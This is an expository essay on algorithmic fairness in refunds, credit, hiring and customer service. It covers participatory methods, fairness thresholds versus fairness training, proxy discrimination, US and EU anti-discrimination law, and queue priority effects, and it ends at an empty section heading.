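In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to choose the traits to protect, the fairness criteria and the limits for a credit-rating system. The participants wanted to protect many traits that the law does not cover, and they matched different criteria to different traits. They also set stricter limits than experts usually do, and some preferred to design their own criterion.

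### One model for each person

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year on an algorithm to balance need against distance, with 23 participants from the staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations.

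Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation, given facts such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last donation. Software then fitted a model to their answers, with a weight for each fact. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Fifteen people finished both and chose the one that better represented their views, without knowing which was which. Lee and colleagues report that ten chose the learned model. On 50 new questions, the learned models matched people's answers about 83% of the time on average, and the written rules about 78%. However, many participants had made the learned model last, so it may simply have reflected their latest opinion.

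How people were asked also changed their answers. One staff member prioritized travel time when comparing organizations but favoured poorer areas when writing a rule. Several participants found the comparisons emotional because they thought of real organizations, and one found rule-writing "robotic". So these methods partly create the standard they are supposed to measure, and whoever picks the method has some influence over the result.

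The software combines the models through a vote. For each donation, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and a recipient earns more points for a higher place. Nearly all the participants wanted some groups' votes to count more than others'. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the recipients that got the least would have received about 20% of the donations, compared with 5% when staff chose. The median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Choosing recipients at random spread the food more evenly still, so an even spread alone doesn't show that anyone's judgment was needed. The participants' algorithm also sent more food to poorer areas than either the staff or random choice did, which is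 better evidence. But the study didn't compare the algorithm with a simple formula for need and distance, which might have done as well.

### Estimating the decision people deserved

Organizations often have years of past decisions and no verdicts on whether they were fair. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, try to recover a fair standard from the unfair decisions themselves. Their target is the "desert decision", the one that a person deserved given their actions, efforts or abilities. No record contains it, so they need three assumptions:

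- Among people whose files are otherwise the same, the deserved decision does not depend on the group.
- Mistakes go in one direction only. Staff may have refused deserving customers from B and paid undeserving customers from A, but never the reverse.
- Some extra fact helps to predict what people deserved but had no effect on how staff discriminated.

Suppose the shop discovers that some of its kettles came from a faulty batch, which the staff did not know when they decided the claims. They had paid these shares:

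| | Faulty batch | Other kettles |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 82% | 46% |
| Group B | 60% | 30% |

Let y be the share of faulty-batch claims that deserved payment, and x the share for other kettles. Staff refused the same fraction of B's deserving claims in both columns, so B's payment rates are in the same ratio as the deserving shares, and y = 2x. Staff also paid the same fraction of A's undeserving claims in both columns, so A's refusal rates, 18% and 54%, are in the same ratio as the undeserving shares, and 1 − y = (1 − x)/3. Solving the two equations gives x = 40% and y = 80%. The shop can therefore infer, without reopening any claims, that staff refused a quarter of B's deserving claims and paid a tenth of A's undeserving ones.

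Zhang, Ying and Miao apply the method to a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers 4,870 invented résumés. Employers called back 9.65% of those with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. The extra fact was the researchers' own grade for each résumé, which employers never saw. They estimate that about 1.6% of all the employers' decisions differed from the deserved ones. Discrimination was concentrated in certain jobs, especially sales representative, where one cluster of deserving black applicants had about a 60% chance of rejection. An ordinary model trained on the employers' decisions would reject 65% of the résumés with black-sounding names that the new method would call back.

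The assumption about one-way mistakes seems the weakest, because carelessness can violate it as easily as prejudice can. If the shop's staff had also refused one in ten of A's deserving claims, A's rates would have been 74% and 42%, and the method would have estimated the deserved shares at 71% and 36% instead of 80% and 40%. Zhang, Ying and Miao provide formulas for calculating how a suspected rate of such mistakes would change the estimates. Data can sometimes disprove one of the three assumptions but can never prove all of them.

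### Preference training and written principles

Language models pick up standards of fairness less directly. In preference training, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to give each reply a score, r, so that

P(people choose reply 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If one reply scores one point higher than another, about 73% of people would choose it. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring replies.

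Overall ratings of single conversations are a poor way to teach fairness between customers. A rater gives one verdict on accuracy, tone, helpfulness and fairness together, and sees one conversation at a time. Suppose a support chatbot offers fluent writers a refund and sends clumsy writers a link to the returns policy. Each reply may look reasonable, since no rater sees the two side by side.

Developers can also write principles down and have a model apply them. Anthropic does this for its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it in training to produce artificial examples and rank responses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, describes the new version as a move away from a simple list of principles. The new constitution relies more on reasoning from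 principles than on rigid rules, though it keeps a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

People wrote the principles, but the model's interpretation determines what they mean in a particular case, and the model learned to interpret language from human text. Askell and Carlsmith credit several Claude models as contributors to *Claude's constitution*, so earlier training has also had some influence on the principles. A hard constraint that exists only in training is not a fixed fairness rule, because no code enforces it.

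OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Uphold fairness" among the spec's rules. That phrase alone does not specify whether a refund desk should equalize payments across all claims or only valid ones.

### Can anyone write fairness down?

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen contrast top-down machine ethics, in which designers program explicit principles, with a bottom-up approach, in which a machine acquires its standards through learning or experience. They expected machines to need both. When a designer chooses which gap to penalize, the penalty is top-down in this sense, even though it works through training. Jung and colleagues' method is mostly bottom-up.

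Some philosophers doubt that the top-down approach could ever be enough. John McDowell argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that nobody can codify what a good person knows. However carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to their author. This might happen because, as Jonathan Dancy argues, the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. For example, five earlier refund claims are normally a reason to doubt a customer's sixth, but they are a reason to believe it if all five parcels passed through a depot that crushes boxes.

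Learning from examples does not automatically solve Dancy's problem. The learned models in the food study give every fact a fixed weight, whatever the other facts are. Some participants preferred their own rules because the learned model had learned a pattern they disagreed with, such as giving steadily more weight to larger organizations. Lee and colleagues also tried more flexible models, but the simple ones predicted people's answers best. That may only be because each person gave too few answers for the flexible models to learn the exceptions.

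Defenders of rules can accept that every rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, because their argument concerns what an organization owes to the people it makes decisions about. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a government fails to make law at all if its rules are secret, unintelligible or constantly changing. Brad Hooker's objection to Dancy is that people would struggle to trust someone who follows no principles, because they could not predict what that person would do. One participant in the food study chose his written rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles and not from case-by-case decisions.

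OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a similar reason for publishing its rules: people need to understand how AI treats them, and why, before they can challenge that treatment. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar criticizes Anthropic's constitution for Claude on this ground, because it addresses Claude first and the people Claude affects only second.

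The case for fixed rules is stronger for refunds. Claims are numerous and similar, and a customer can check a rule such as "we pay if the photo shows damage", whereas she can do nothing if told that a model fitted to 2,000 verdicts ranked her claim too low. But verdicts can still help the shop find the rule. One volunteer in the food study had sometimes favoured small organizations and sometimes large ones, and noticed the inconsistency only when writing a rule that size should not matter. New comparisons were then used to test the rule.

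### Whose prejudices?

A standard learned from people's judgments can reproduce their prejudices, and adding more judges will not necessarily help. Suppose each judge underrates clumsily worded claims by ten points and also makes random errors of about 20 points. Averaging over 100 judges cuts the random error to about two points but leaves the shared prejudice at ten.

Lee and colleagues tried to limit this by withholding each recipient's address and type, which might have revealed the clients' race, sex or age. This is a blindness rule applied to the people making the judgments. Like other such rules, it can be undermined by proxies for the hidden traits, such as a neighbourhood's poverty rate. All but one of the participants were white. The people who ate the food did not take part, and staff of the recipient organizations represented them.

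The form of the question also affects what a prejudiced judge can do. The students in Jung and colleagues' experiment could only ask for equal treatment, so a prejudiced student could leave a pair unprotected but could not demand that one defendant do better than the other. The full version, with four answers, lacks this safeguard because a judge can require that A do at least as well as B.

The usual reply is that rule writers have prejudices too. Data & Society (2023) describes online benefit systems that privileged designers built with users like themselves in mind. Poor people, older people and people who did not speak English then struggled to get the benefits they needed. Luo and colleagues warn that experts can introduce bias through the traits and criteria they choose.

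The reply is correct, but a prejudice is easier to find in a written rule than in a set of verdicts. If a refund policy requires "clear English", anyone can read the clause and object to it. The shop has to search for a prejudice spread over 2,000 verdicts, for example by fitting separate standards to judges from groups A and B and comparing them. Omissions from written rules can also be hard to find. The benefit systems could fail older people without a clause excluding them, so reading the rules might not have revealed the problem. Data & Society thinks that testing the systems with users could have prevented the harm, which is a strong argument for asking the people affected even when the result will be a written rule.

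## Accuracy, group data and the law: the two compared

An organization with a fairness standard can apply it by taking an ordinary model and giving each group its own cut-off, or by training a model with a fairness objective and giving everyone the same cut-off. The largest comparison so far does not support many researchers' assumption that the second method would lose less accuracy. They assumed this because training can adjust the whole model, while separate cut-offs change only one number per group.

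### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 11,000 models on six datasets. Five came from the 2018 American Community Survey and covered between 0.6 million and 2.3 million people each. Models trained on these predicted income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, changes of address and employment. Models trained on the sixth, a medical survey of 49,075 people, predicted who would use health services heavily. The protected trait was race. They ran each census task twice, once with four racial groups and once with two. Together with the medical survey, this made 11 scenarios, each with 1,000 models.

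Every scenario included four ordinary types of model and 16 that combined an ordinary type with a fairness method. Two of the fairness methods change the data before training. The others, including both versions of the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues, work during training. Cruz and Hardt trained each of the 20 types 50 times with different random settings, so that no method would do worse just because it was badly tuned. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in either of the rates that equalized odds compares.

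Earlier comparisons had two flaws. They usually required the thresholds to equalize error rates exactly but allowed the rival method a small gap, which reduces accuracy less. They also started from different models, so a fairness method could come out ahead because its underlying scores were better. Cruz and Hardt fixed the first flaw by writing software that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. They invented a step called unprocessing to address the second.

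Suppose a fairness-trained model is 78% accurate with a gap of two points, and an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 12, so neither is better on both counts. To unprocess the first model, engineers keep its scores, drop the fairness requirement and choose the cut-off for each group that gives the fewest errors. If the result is 79% accurate, the ordinary model has the better scores. The engineers can then set cut-offs on those scores that produce a two-point gap, and compare the resulting accuracy with the fairness-trained model's 78%.

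In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, ignoring fairness, and then set group-specific thresholds on its scores. At every permitted gap, those thresholds matched or beat all 1,000 models, within the margin of statistical error. Calculating the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were ready, whereas the main version of the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was built on, and longer on some datasets.

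Moritz Hardt also co-wrote the 2016 paper that proposed these thresholds, so he had a stake in the result, but the code and the results for every model are public.

Fairness training can still be useful. In three of the five main datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that such methods may simply benefit from more computation. A team that wants the best scores should probably include a few fairness-trained models among its candidates, choose the most accurate, and then set its thresholds.

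The test covers only error-rate criteria and tabular data, meaning records with a fixed set of fields. It does not cover a refund model that reads free text or photographs. Results were much less certain for the medical survey, the smallest dataset, than for the others. The best-performing method also requires each person's race as an input at the time of the decision.

### Why a good score is enough

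Cruz and Hardt think their result is unsurprising, because Hardt and colleagues had already proved most of it in theory. The earlier theorem concerns the best possible score, which is the true probability that a case deserves a favourable decision, given everything in the file, including the group. For any criterion that depends only on decisions, outcomes and groups, some rule that uses only this score and the group is as good as any rule that uses the whole file.

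Suppose an elaborate model assesses 100 claims from group B, each with a true 40% chance of being valid, and pays 30 of them. The 40% already takes the whole file into account, so the model cannot use the files to separate valid claims from invalid ones any further. On average, it therefore pays 12 valid claims and 18 invalid ones. A lottery that pays 30% of the same claims produces the same errors on average and the same gap between groups. A lottery can replace the model in this way at every score, so the elaborate model has no advantage over lotteries set for each score.

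The true probability cannot be learned exactly from a finite set of records, but Hardt and colleagues also showed that a nearly perfect score gives nearly optimal decisions. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) proves a related result for two other criteria, one of which is equal rates of wrongly favourable decisions. As the original model approaches the best possible model and the amount of data grows, the corrected model approaches the best fair rule.

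Calibration alone is not enough. The shop that gave every claim from group B a score of 0.39 had calibrated scores, but any threshold would have treated all those claims the same way.

### Where thresholds fail badly

In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) built two cases in which correcting a finished model gives predictions no better than chance, even though an accurate and fair model exists.

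In a hypothetical example, half of all cases deserve a yes. Group A accounts for 95% of the deserving cases, and group B accounts for 95% of the undeserving ones. The only input besides group membership points to the right answer 90% of the time in both groups.

| Group | Other input | Chance that the case deserves a yes | Single cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-offs of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
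| A | Yes | 99.4% | Approve | Approve |
| A | No | 67.9% | Approve | Refuse |
| B | Yes | 32.1% | Refuse | Approve |
| B | No | 0.6% | Refuse | Refuse |

The most accurate model approves everyone in A and nobody in B, and is right 95% of the time. If the engineers can correct only these yes-or-no answers, they can equalize the error rates only by approving the same share of both groups at random, because the answers depend only on the group. The result is right half the time. But a model that ignored the group and used the other input would be right 90% of the time, with equal error rates.

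If the engineers have kept the scores, they can reproduce exactly that 90% model by setting a separate threshold for each group, as the last column of the table shows. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) makes the same distinction in general terms. Setting thresholds on the best possible score keeps the guarantee of optimality, while correcting finished yes-or-no answers may lose it. A company that buys its model from a vendor should therefore ask for the scores as well as the decisions.

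Woodworth and colleagues' other case cannot be solved that way. Suppose the model has to be so simple that it can use only one input. With ordinary training it uses the group, which predicts slightly better, so its scores do not depend on the other input at all. With a fairness requirement during training, it would have used the other input instead. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that designers cannot in general leave fairness until after training. Their own procedure trains the model with an approximate limit on the gap and then corrects it on fresh data.

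Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their 11,000 models. They think this may be because modern methods for tabular data, especially those that combine many small decision trees, produce scores close to the best possible. That seems plausible for a lender with a million records, but less so for a shop with a few thousand claims or a vendor's five-question scorecard.

### The best trade-offs anyone can reach

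Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, work out what the best trade-offs look like however engineers build the system. They consider every possible decision rule, including rules that use the protected trait, and keep those that no other rule beats on both the organization's gain and one chosen measure of fairness. Every rule that survives turns out to be a set of group-specific thresholds on the probability of success. (With scores as coarse as the refund table's, a lottery at the cut-off is still necessary.)

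If a rule that equalizes approval rates pays a weaker claim and refuses a stronger one from the same group, swapping the two decisions saves the shop money without changing the group's approval rate. The best rule leaves no such swap to make, so within each group it pays claims above a cut-off and refuses those below it.

For other measures of fairness, the best rule can be perverse. Wilms and Heitz simulate a decision whose benefit depends on who receives it, such as a treatment that helps the sick as much as it harms the healthy. The organization gains 1 from each correct treatment and loses 0.5 from each wrong one, and the fairness measure is the difference in average benefit between two groups. If the organization ignores fairness, it treats everyone whose chance of being sick is at least a third. To bring the difference below about 0.18, its best rule treats members of one group only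 if their chance of being sick is *below* a cut-off. The rule narrows the gap by harming the better-off group, including the people in it who most need treatment. This is an extreme form of levelling down, like that of the bank that turned away its most reliable applicants to satisfy equal precision. A trained objective aimed at the same measure would tend towards the same rule, but there would be no written cut-off for anyone to see and object to.

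The best available trade-offs between fairness and performance depend only on the distribution of probabilities within each group, the gains and losses, and the fairness measure. An auditor who can estimate those distributions can calculate how much fairer a company's system could be at the same level of performance, without rebuilding the model. This could be useful in American discrimination cases, where a judge may have to decide whether the company could have met its goal with less inequality.

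Wilms and Heitz also tested their thresholds on the Adult census records, comparing them with a method that trains a model for both accuracy and equal approval rates. Neither model had the protected trait as an input, but the thresholds used it at decision time. The thresholds gave better trade-offs throughout. However, the trained model was less accurate even where fairness played no part and both groups should have had the same cut-off. Some of its disadvantage therefore came from the algorithm rather than from its lack of group data.

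When Wilms and Heitz allowed a gap of five points in approval rates between two groups, the trained model learned to apply group-specific thresholds without being given group membership. They sorted people into 25 bands by estimated probability and looked at how often the model approved each band. It started approving one group at a lower probability than the other, though approval rates changed gradually rather than at a sharp cutoff. Wilms and Heitz call this a single anecdote, but they expect it to hold widely. Their theorem handles one fairness measure at a time, so it does not cover equalized odds.

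### Guessing the group

The main practical advantage of a trained objective is that it needs group data only during training. But how can the finished model treat the groups differently without data on who belongs to which?

*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) gives formulas for the best rule both with and without the protected trait. For equal approval rates at the refund desk, the best rule that cannot see the group pays a claim if

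p(x) > c + μ × [P(A | x)/P(A) − P(B | x)/P(B)]

Here p(x) is the chance that the claim is valid, given the file x, and c is the ordinary cut-off of 0.6. P(A | x) is the chance that the customer belongs to group A, judging by the file, P(A) is that group's share of all customers, and μ grows as the permitted gap shrinks. With two equal groups and μ = 0.1, the cut-off becomes

0.6 + 0.2 × [P(A | x) − P(B | x)]

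A customer whose file clearly shows membership of group A faces a cut-off of 0.8, and one whose file clearly shows membership of group B faces 0.4. If the file gives no indication of group, the cut-off stays at 0.6. So the trained model also uses group-specific thresholds, but applies them according to how much each customer resembles a member of the group. A second-language customer who writes fluently, and whose file looks 90% likely to come from group A, faces a cut-off of 0.76. If her claim scores 0.7, it would be paid under the ordinary model but refused under the model trained to help her group.

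### The case against trained blindness

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object to all methods that use the protected trait in training but withhold it from the finished model. If the other inputs fully reveal the group, a sufficiently flexible model can reconstruct it and do anything a model with direct access could. Lipton and colleagues see no reason the law should treat the two models differently.

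If the other inputs reveal the group only partly, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group over people who belong to it. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates, with past hiring decisions based only on work experience. On average, the women had less experience than the men (5 years against 11) and longer hair. A model trained to equalize hiring rates did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have qualified them.

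The researchers then used about 9,000 real applications, submitted over 11 years, to a master's programme in computer science. The programme had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. An applicant's sex could be predicted from the files only slightly better than chance. On the test records, fairness training changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection, five of them for women. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which shares an author with the earlier paper, points out that such a model favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. It therefore penalizes a woman who enters a male-dominated subfield, which could reinforce the pattern that the correction was supposed to weaken.

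Fairness training can also be less accurate than thresholds set separately for each group. Lipton and colleagues prove that, for given approval rates in the two groups, no rule is more accurate than approving the cases in each group that are most likely to have a positive outcome, and that only thresholds that use the group can always do this. In the admissions data, the ordinary model admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. Fairness training raised this to at most 77.6%. Thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a further accuracy loss of less than one percentage point. On four of five public datasets, thresholds brought the two rates closer together than fairness training did at the same accuracy. On the fifth, both methods made the rates approximately equal.

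The refund table gives a similar result for equal opportunity. Suppose 80% of B's claims in the 0.4 band are clumsily worded but only 10% of A's are, and that within the band the wording is unrelated to whether a claim is valid. A trained model that cannot see the group might pay all the clumsily worded claims in the band.

| | Thresholds that use the group | Trained model that uses the wording |
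|---|---|---|
| Extra claims paid, A | 0 | 20 |
| Extra claims paid, B | 232 | 240 |
| Valid claims paid, A | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Valid claims paid, B | 82.8% | 83.6% |
| Extra cost to the shop | 116 | 130 |

The trained model costs the shop 12% more and produces a slightly worse match. It also rejects the claims of 60 fluent writers from B, though these claims are exactly as strong as the ones it pays.

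Lipton and colleagues also object that a company can improve its results by collecting data that reveal the protected trait but are irrelevant to the decision. They add that a model trained this way no longer produces a reliable estimate of anything, so a manager cannot tell what a score of 0.7 means. They would rather estimate the probability as accurately as possible and correct for unfairness openly when making the decision.

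Parts of this argument can be challenged. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy theorem concerns equal approval rates. The theorem also assumes that the true probabilities are known, and Woodworth and colleagues' example of the overly simple model shows what can happen when they are not.

The hair example is also convenient because hair length did not cause the women's disadvantage. At the refund desk, wording did cause the disadvantage, because staff used to refuse clumsily written claims whoever wrote them. A correction based on wording helps the people hurt by the old practice, including first-language customers who write badly, whereas a threshold based on first language also helps fluent second-language writers who lost nothing. When the proxy is the cause of the unfairness, adjusting for it can be fairer than using the group. But the shop should then say that it is adjusting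 for wording, and a penalty on the gap between groups does not limit the model to that proxy.

The law may allow a company to consider group membership when designing a system but forbid it from doing so when deciding about a person. In that case, the less accurate method may be the only lawful one.

### American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact, which is an unjustified harmful effect of a neutral practice. Disparate treatment includes decisions based openly on a protected trait and intentional discrimination through a proxy. A group-specific threshold uses the trait openly. A model trained for fairness but not given the trait at decision time does not, but Lipton and colleagues argue that it may use the trait indirectly through proxies.

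Since 1991, Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer whose hiring model counts as such a test therefore cannot set different thresholds for these groups, the method that performed best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison.

A better argument for fairness training rests on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few black candidates had passed, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment. But the Court still allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. Lipton and colleagues accept that training a blind model for fairness resembles such advance design. It is unsettled whether a court would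 agree after seeing a model reject women for having short hair.

Disparate-impact liability has given companies a reason to look for gaps between groups and reduce them, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and the Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement of disparate-impact claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Neither step repealed a statute, and workers can still sue for disparate impact under Title VII.

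Credit law has changed more. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a revision of Regulation B in November 2025 and published the final version on April 22, 2026 (CFPB, 2026). The new rule removes disparate impact as a ground for liability under the Act (Steptoe, *CFPB finalizes rule narrowing fair lending regulations*). It took effect on July 21, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

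The treatment of proxies matters more for the choice between rules and objectives. The proposal, as quoted in Hinshaw's *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*, kept liability for neutral criteria that act as proxies "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected trait. Steptoe describes the final rule as largely following the proposal, and Financial Services Perspectives (2026) confirms that intentional use of proxies still counts as discrimination. The word "advantaging" poses a problem for fairness training. A lender that penalizes the gap between two racial groups intends to raise one group's approval rate, and the model may do so through proxies. A critic could argue that the rule forbids this. A lender that searches among ordinary models for an accurate one with a smaller gap faces less legal risk, because no part of the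 model was trained to favour anyone.

The new rule also removes most of an older exception. Special purpose credit programs allowed lenders to consider a trait such as race to reach people the market had underserved. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that for-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected traits to decide who qualifies.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued over the rule on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), which comes from an organization representing the plaintiffs. It was the second such suit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The Fair Housing Act and state laws still apply, according to Financial Services Perspectives, so a mortgage lender cannot simply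 stop measuring gaps.

Neither Title VII nor the credit act covers refunds. But California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which governs how businesses treat customers, lists primary language among its protected traits. A California shop that set a separate refund threshold for second-language customers would be openly using a protected trait, even if it meant to help them.

### European law

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers goods and services as well as jobs, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Intent is not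 required, and the EU has not retreated from the rule on indirect discrimination as the United States has from disparate impact.

A shop can defend a neutral cut-off by showing that it is justified. A threshold that depends on ethnic origin is much harder to defend, because the directive contains no comparable general defence for direct discrimination. The directive lets member states adopt positive action to compensate for disadvantages, but a company would need to show that its threshold falls within such a measure. The Court of Justice also ruled against group-based pricing in *Test-Achats* (2011), when it struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of statistics.

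Wilms and Heitz raise a difficulty with treating group-specific thresholds as direct discrimination. A blind model trained for fairness can end up applying nearly the same thresholds, and it is then hard to say which kind of discrimination, if any, the model commits. A court would clear the model if it looked only at the inputs, but might not if it looked at how the model treats people.

Data protection law also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, even for a good purpose. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a narrow exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit. They may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also limit access,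 keep the data from other parties, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

These conditions suit training and testing far better than thresholds. A developer can use ethnic data to train a model, check the gap and then delete the data. A group-specific threshold would need every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as the system ran, which Article 10(5) does not provide for. The refund desk is unlikely to count as high-risk, so it probably could not rely on Article 10(5). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader replacement that would also cover other AI systems, so a developer needs to check which version applies before collecting any data. First language is not on the list of sensitive data, but the restrictions could still apply to a shop that used it to infer ethnic origin.

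## Customer support: who is served first

A support desk has to open a customer's message before it can decide on a refund. Whether to answer, and how soon, is also a decision about people, and at many companies staff still make it.

### Staff who choose whom to answer

Airlines answer fewer than half of the complaints they receive on social media, so their agents have a lot of discretion. *Racial Bias in Customer Service* analyses more than 57,000 complaints to major US airlines on Twitter, using text mining and facial recognition. In a blog post about the study, co-author Rui (2024) reports that agents answered 49.5% of complaints from white customers, 50.07% from Asian customers and 44.78% from Black customers. According to the University of Pittsburgh's summary, Black customers were 12% less likely to get a reply than similar white customers.

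The study was observational, so some unmeasured difference between the complaints could explain part of the gap. But the gap disappeared when there was no profile picture, which would be odd if the complaints were the cause. The researchers advise companies to hide customers' pictures from their agents.

In an experiment, Alexandra Feldberg and Tami Kim emailed about 6,000 hotels across the United States from 12 invented accounts, varying the senders' names, and asked for restaurant recommendations. According to the excerpt in Sovern's *Report that Racial Bias Widespread in Customer Service*, hotels were significantly more likely to answer senders with typically white names than those with black or Asian names, and gave the white senders 20% more recommendations. In an interview with Darden Ideas to Action, Kim describes a follow-up with names such as Bjorn Anderson and Brad Anderson. Senders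 with foreign-sounding names got worse service in every racial category, which suggests that people who write to the refund desk in a second language could face the same problem.

Giulietti, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in Local Public Services*, found a similar pattern among more than 19,000 American public service providers. Emails signed with black-sounding names were almost four percentage points less likely to get an answer, and the answers they did get were less often cordial. Counting replies therefore misses some of the difference in treatment. Feldberg and Kim write in Behavioral Scientist's *Racism in Customer Service* that some hotel employees sent only a link to Google, while a few recommended dozens of restaurants and added their own notes.

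### What a router would learn from them

Many support desks use a router, software that sorts incoming cases and assigns them to agents. Suppose an airline trains a router to score each complaint by how likely its staff would be to answer it, and puts the complaints with the highest scores first. If the router can tell customers' race from a picture or a proxy, the most accurate score for otherwise identical complaints is about 0.50 for a white customer and 0.45 for a Black customer. Training rewards the router for reproducing this difference because it is present in the records of which complaints staff answered.

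Sorting can make the gap much larger. If each group sends half of these identical complaints and staff have time to answer only half of the total, they will answer every white customer and no Black customer. Real complaints differ in other ways, so the result would be less extreme, but a small bias in the scores can still determine who gets an answer when staff time is short.

Hiding names and pictures works better on staff than on a model, because a model trained on past replies can still learn the gap through proxies in the customers' wording. A better solution is for the airline to have staff rate the urgency of past complaints without seeing who sent them, and train the router to predict those ratings.

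A service script governs what a reply contains. A hotel might require every reply to greet the guest by name and recommend at least five restaurants. This would remove much of the difference in courtesy and effort, but only among guests who get a reply, so the hotel would also need a rule that staff answer every email. A minimum of five restaurants is better than exactly five, because an exact number would stop enthusiastic employees from recommending more and wouldn't help any other guest.

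### The order of the queue

A company that answers every customer still has to decide whom to answer first. First come, first served is the simplest rule. The main alternatives give priority to urgent cases or to valuable customers.

Suppose one agent handles an average of 10 cases an hour, 8 arrive, and half of them have priority. Arrivals and handling times vary at random (in the standard model, handling times follow an exponential distribution), and the agent always finishes one case before starting another. The agent is busy 80% of the time, and a case in progress has six minutes left on average, so a new arrival faces an average of 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 minutes of work on the current case. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* gives formulas for the average wait before the agent starts on a case:

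- First come, first served: 4.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 24 minutes for everyone
- With priority: 4.8 / (1 − 0.4) = 8 minutes for priority cases
- With priority: 4.8 / [(1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.8)] = 40 minutes for ordinary cases

Here 0.8 is the share of the agent's time that all cases take up, and 0.4 is the share that priority cases take up.

Suppose that groups A and B send equally many cases, and that 70% of A's cases and 30% of B's have priority. A's average wait is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 40 = 17.6 minutes, and B's is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 40 = 30.4 minutes. B waits almost 13 minutes longer on average, even though the rule never refers to the groups.

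Whether the gap in waiting times is unfair depends on how priority is assigned. If it is based on urgency, equally urgent cases wait equally long in every group, and the gap exists only because A has more emergencies. This applies the idea of equal opportunity to waiting times. If priority is based on past spending, the gap can't be justified this way, because customers who have spent little need an answer just as much.

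Serving the most urgent cases first is fair only if people judge urgency fairly. *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (2026) studies emergency triage, where staff sort patients by urgency. Patients with the same urgency level were treated differently depending on their age, insurance and language. Some of the age differences may be justified, since staff may have been responding to how vulnerable a patient seemed.

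### Moving the waiting around

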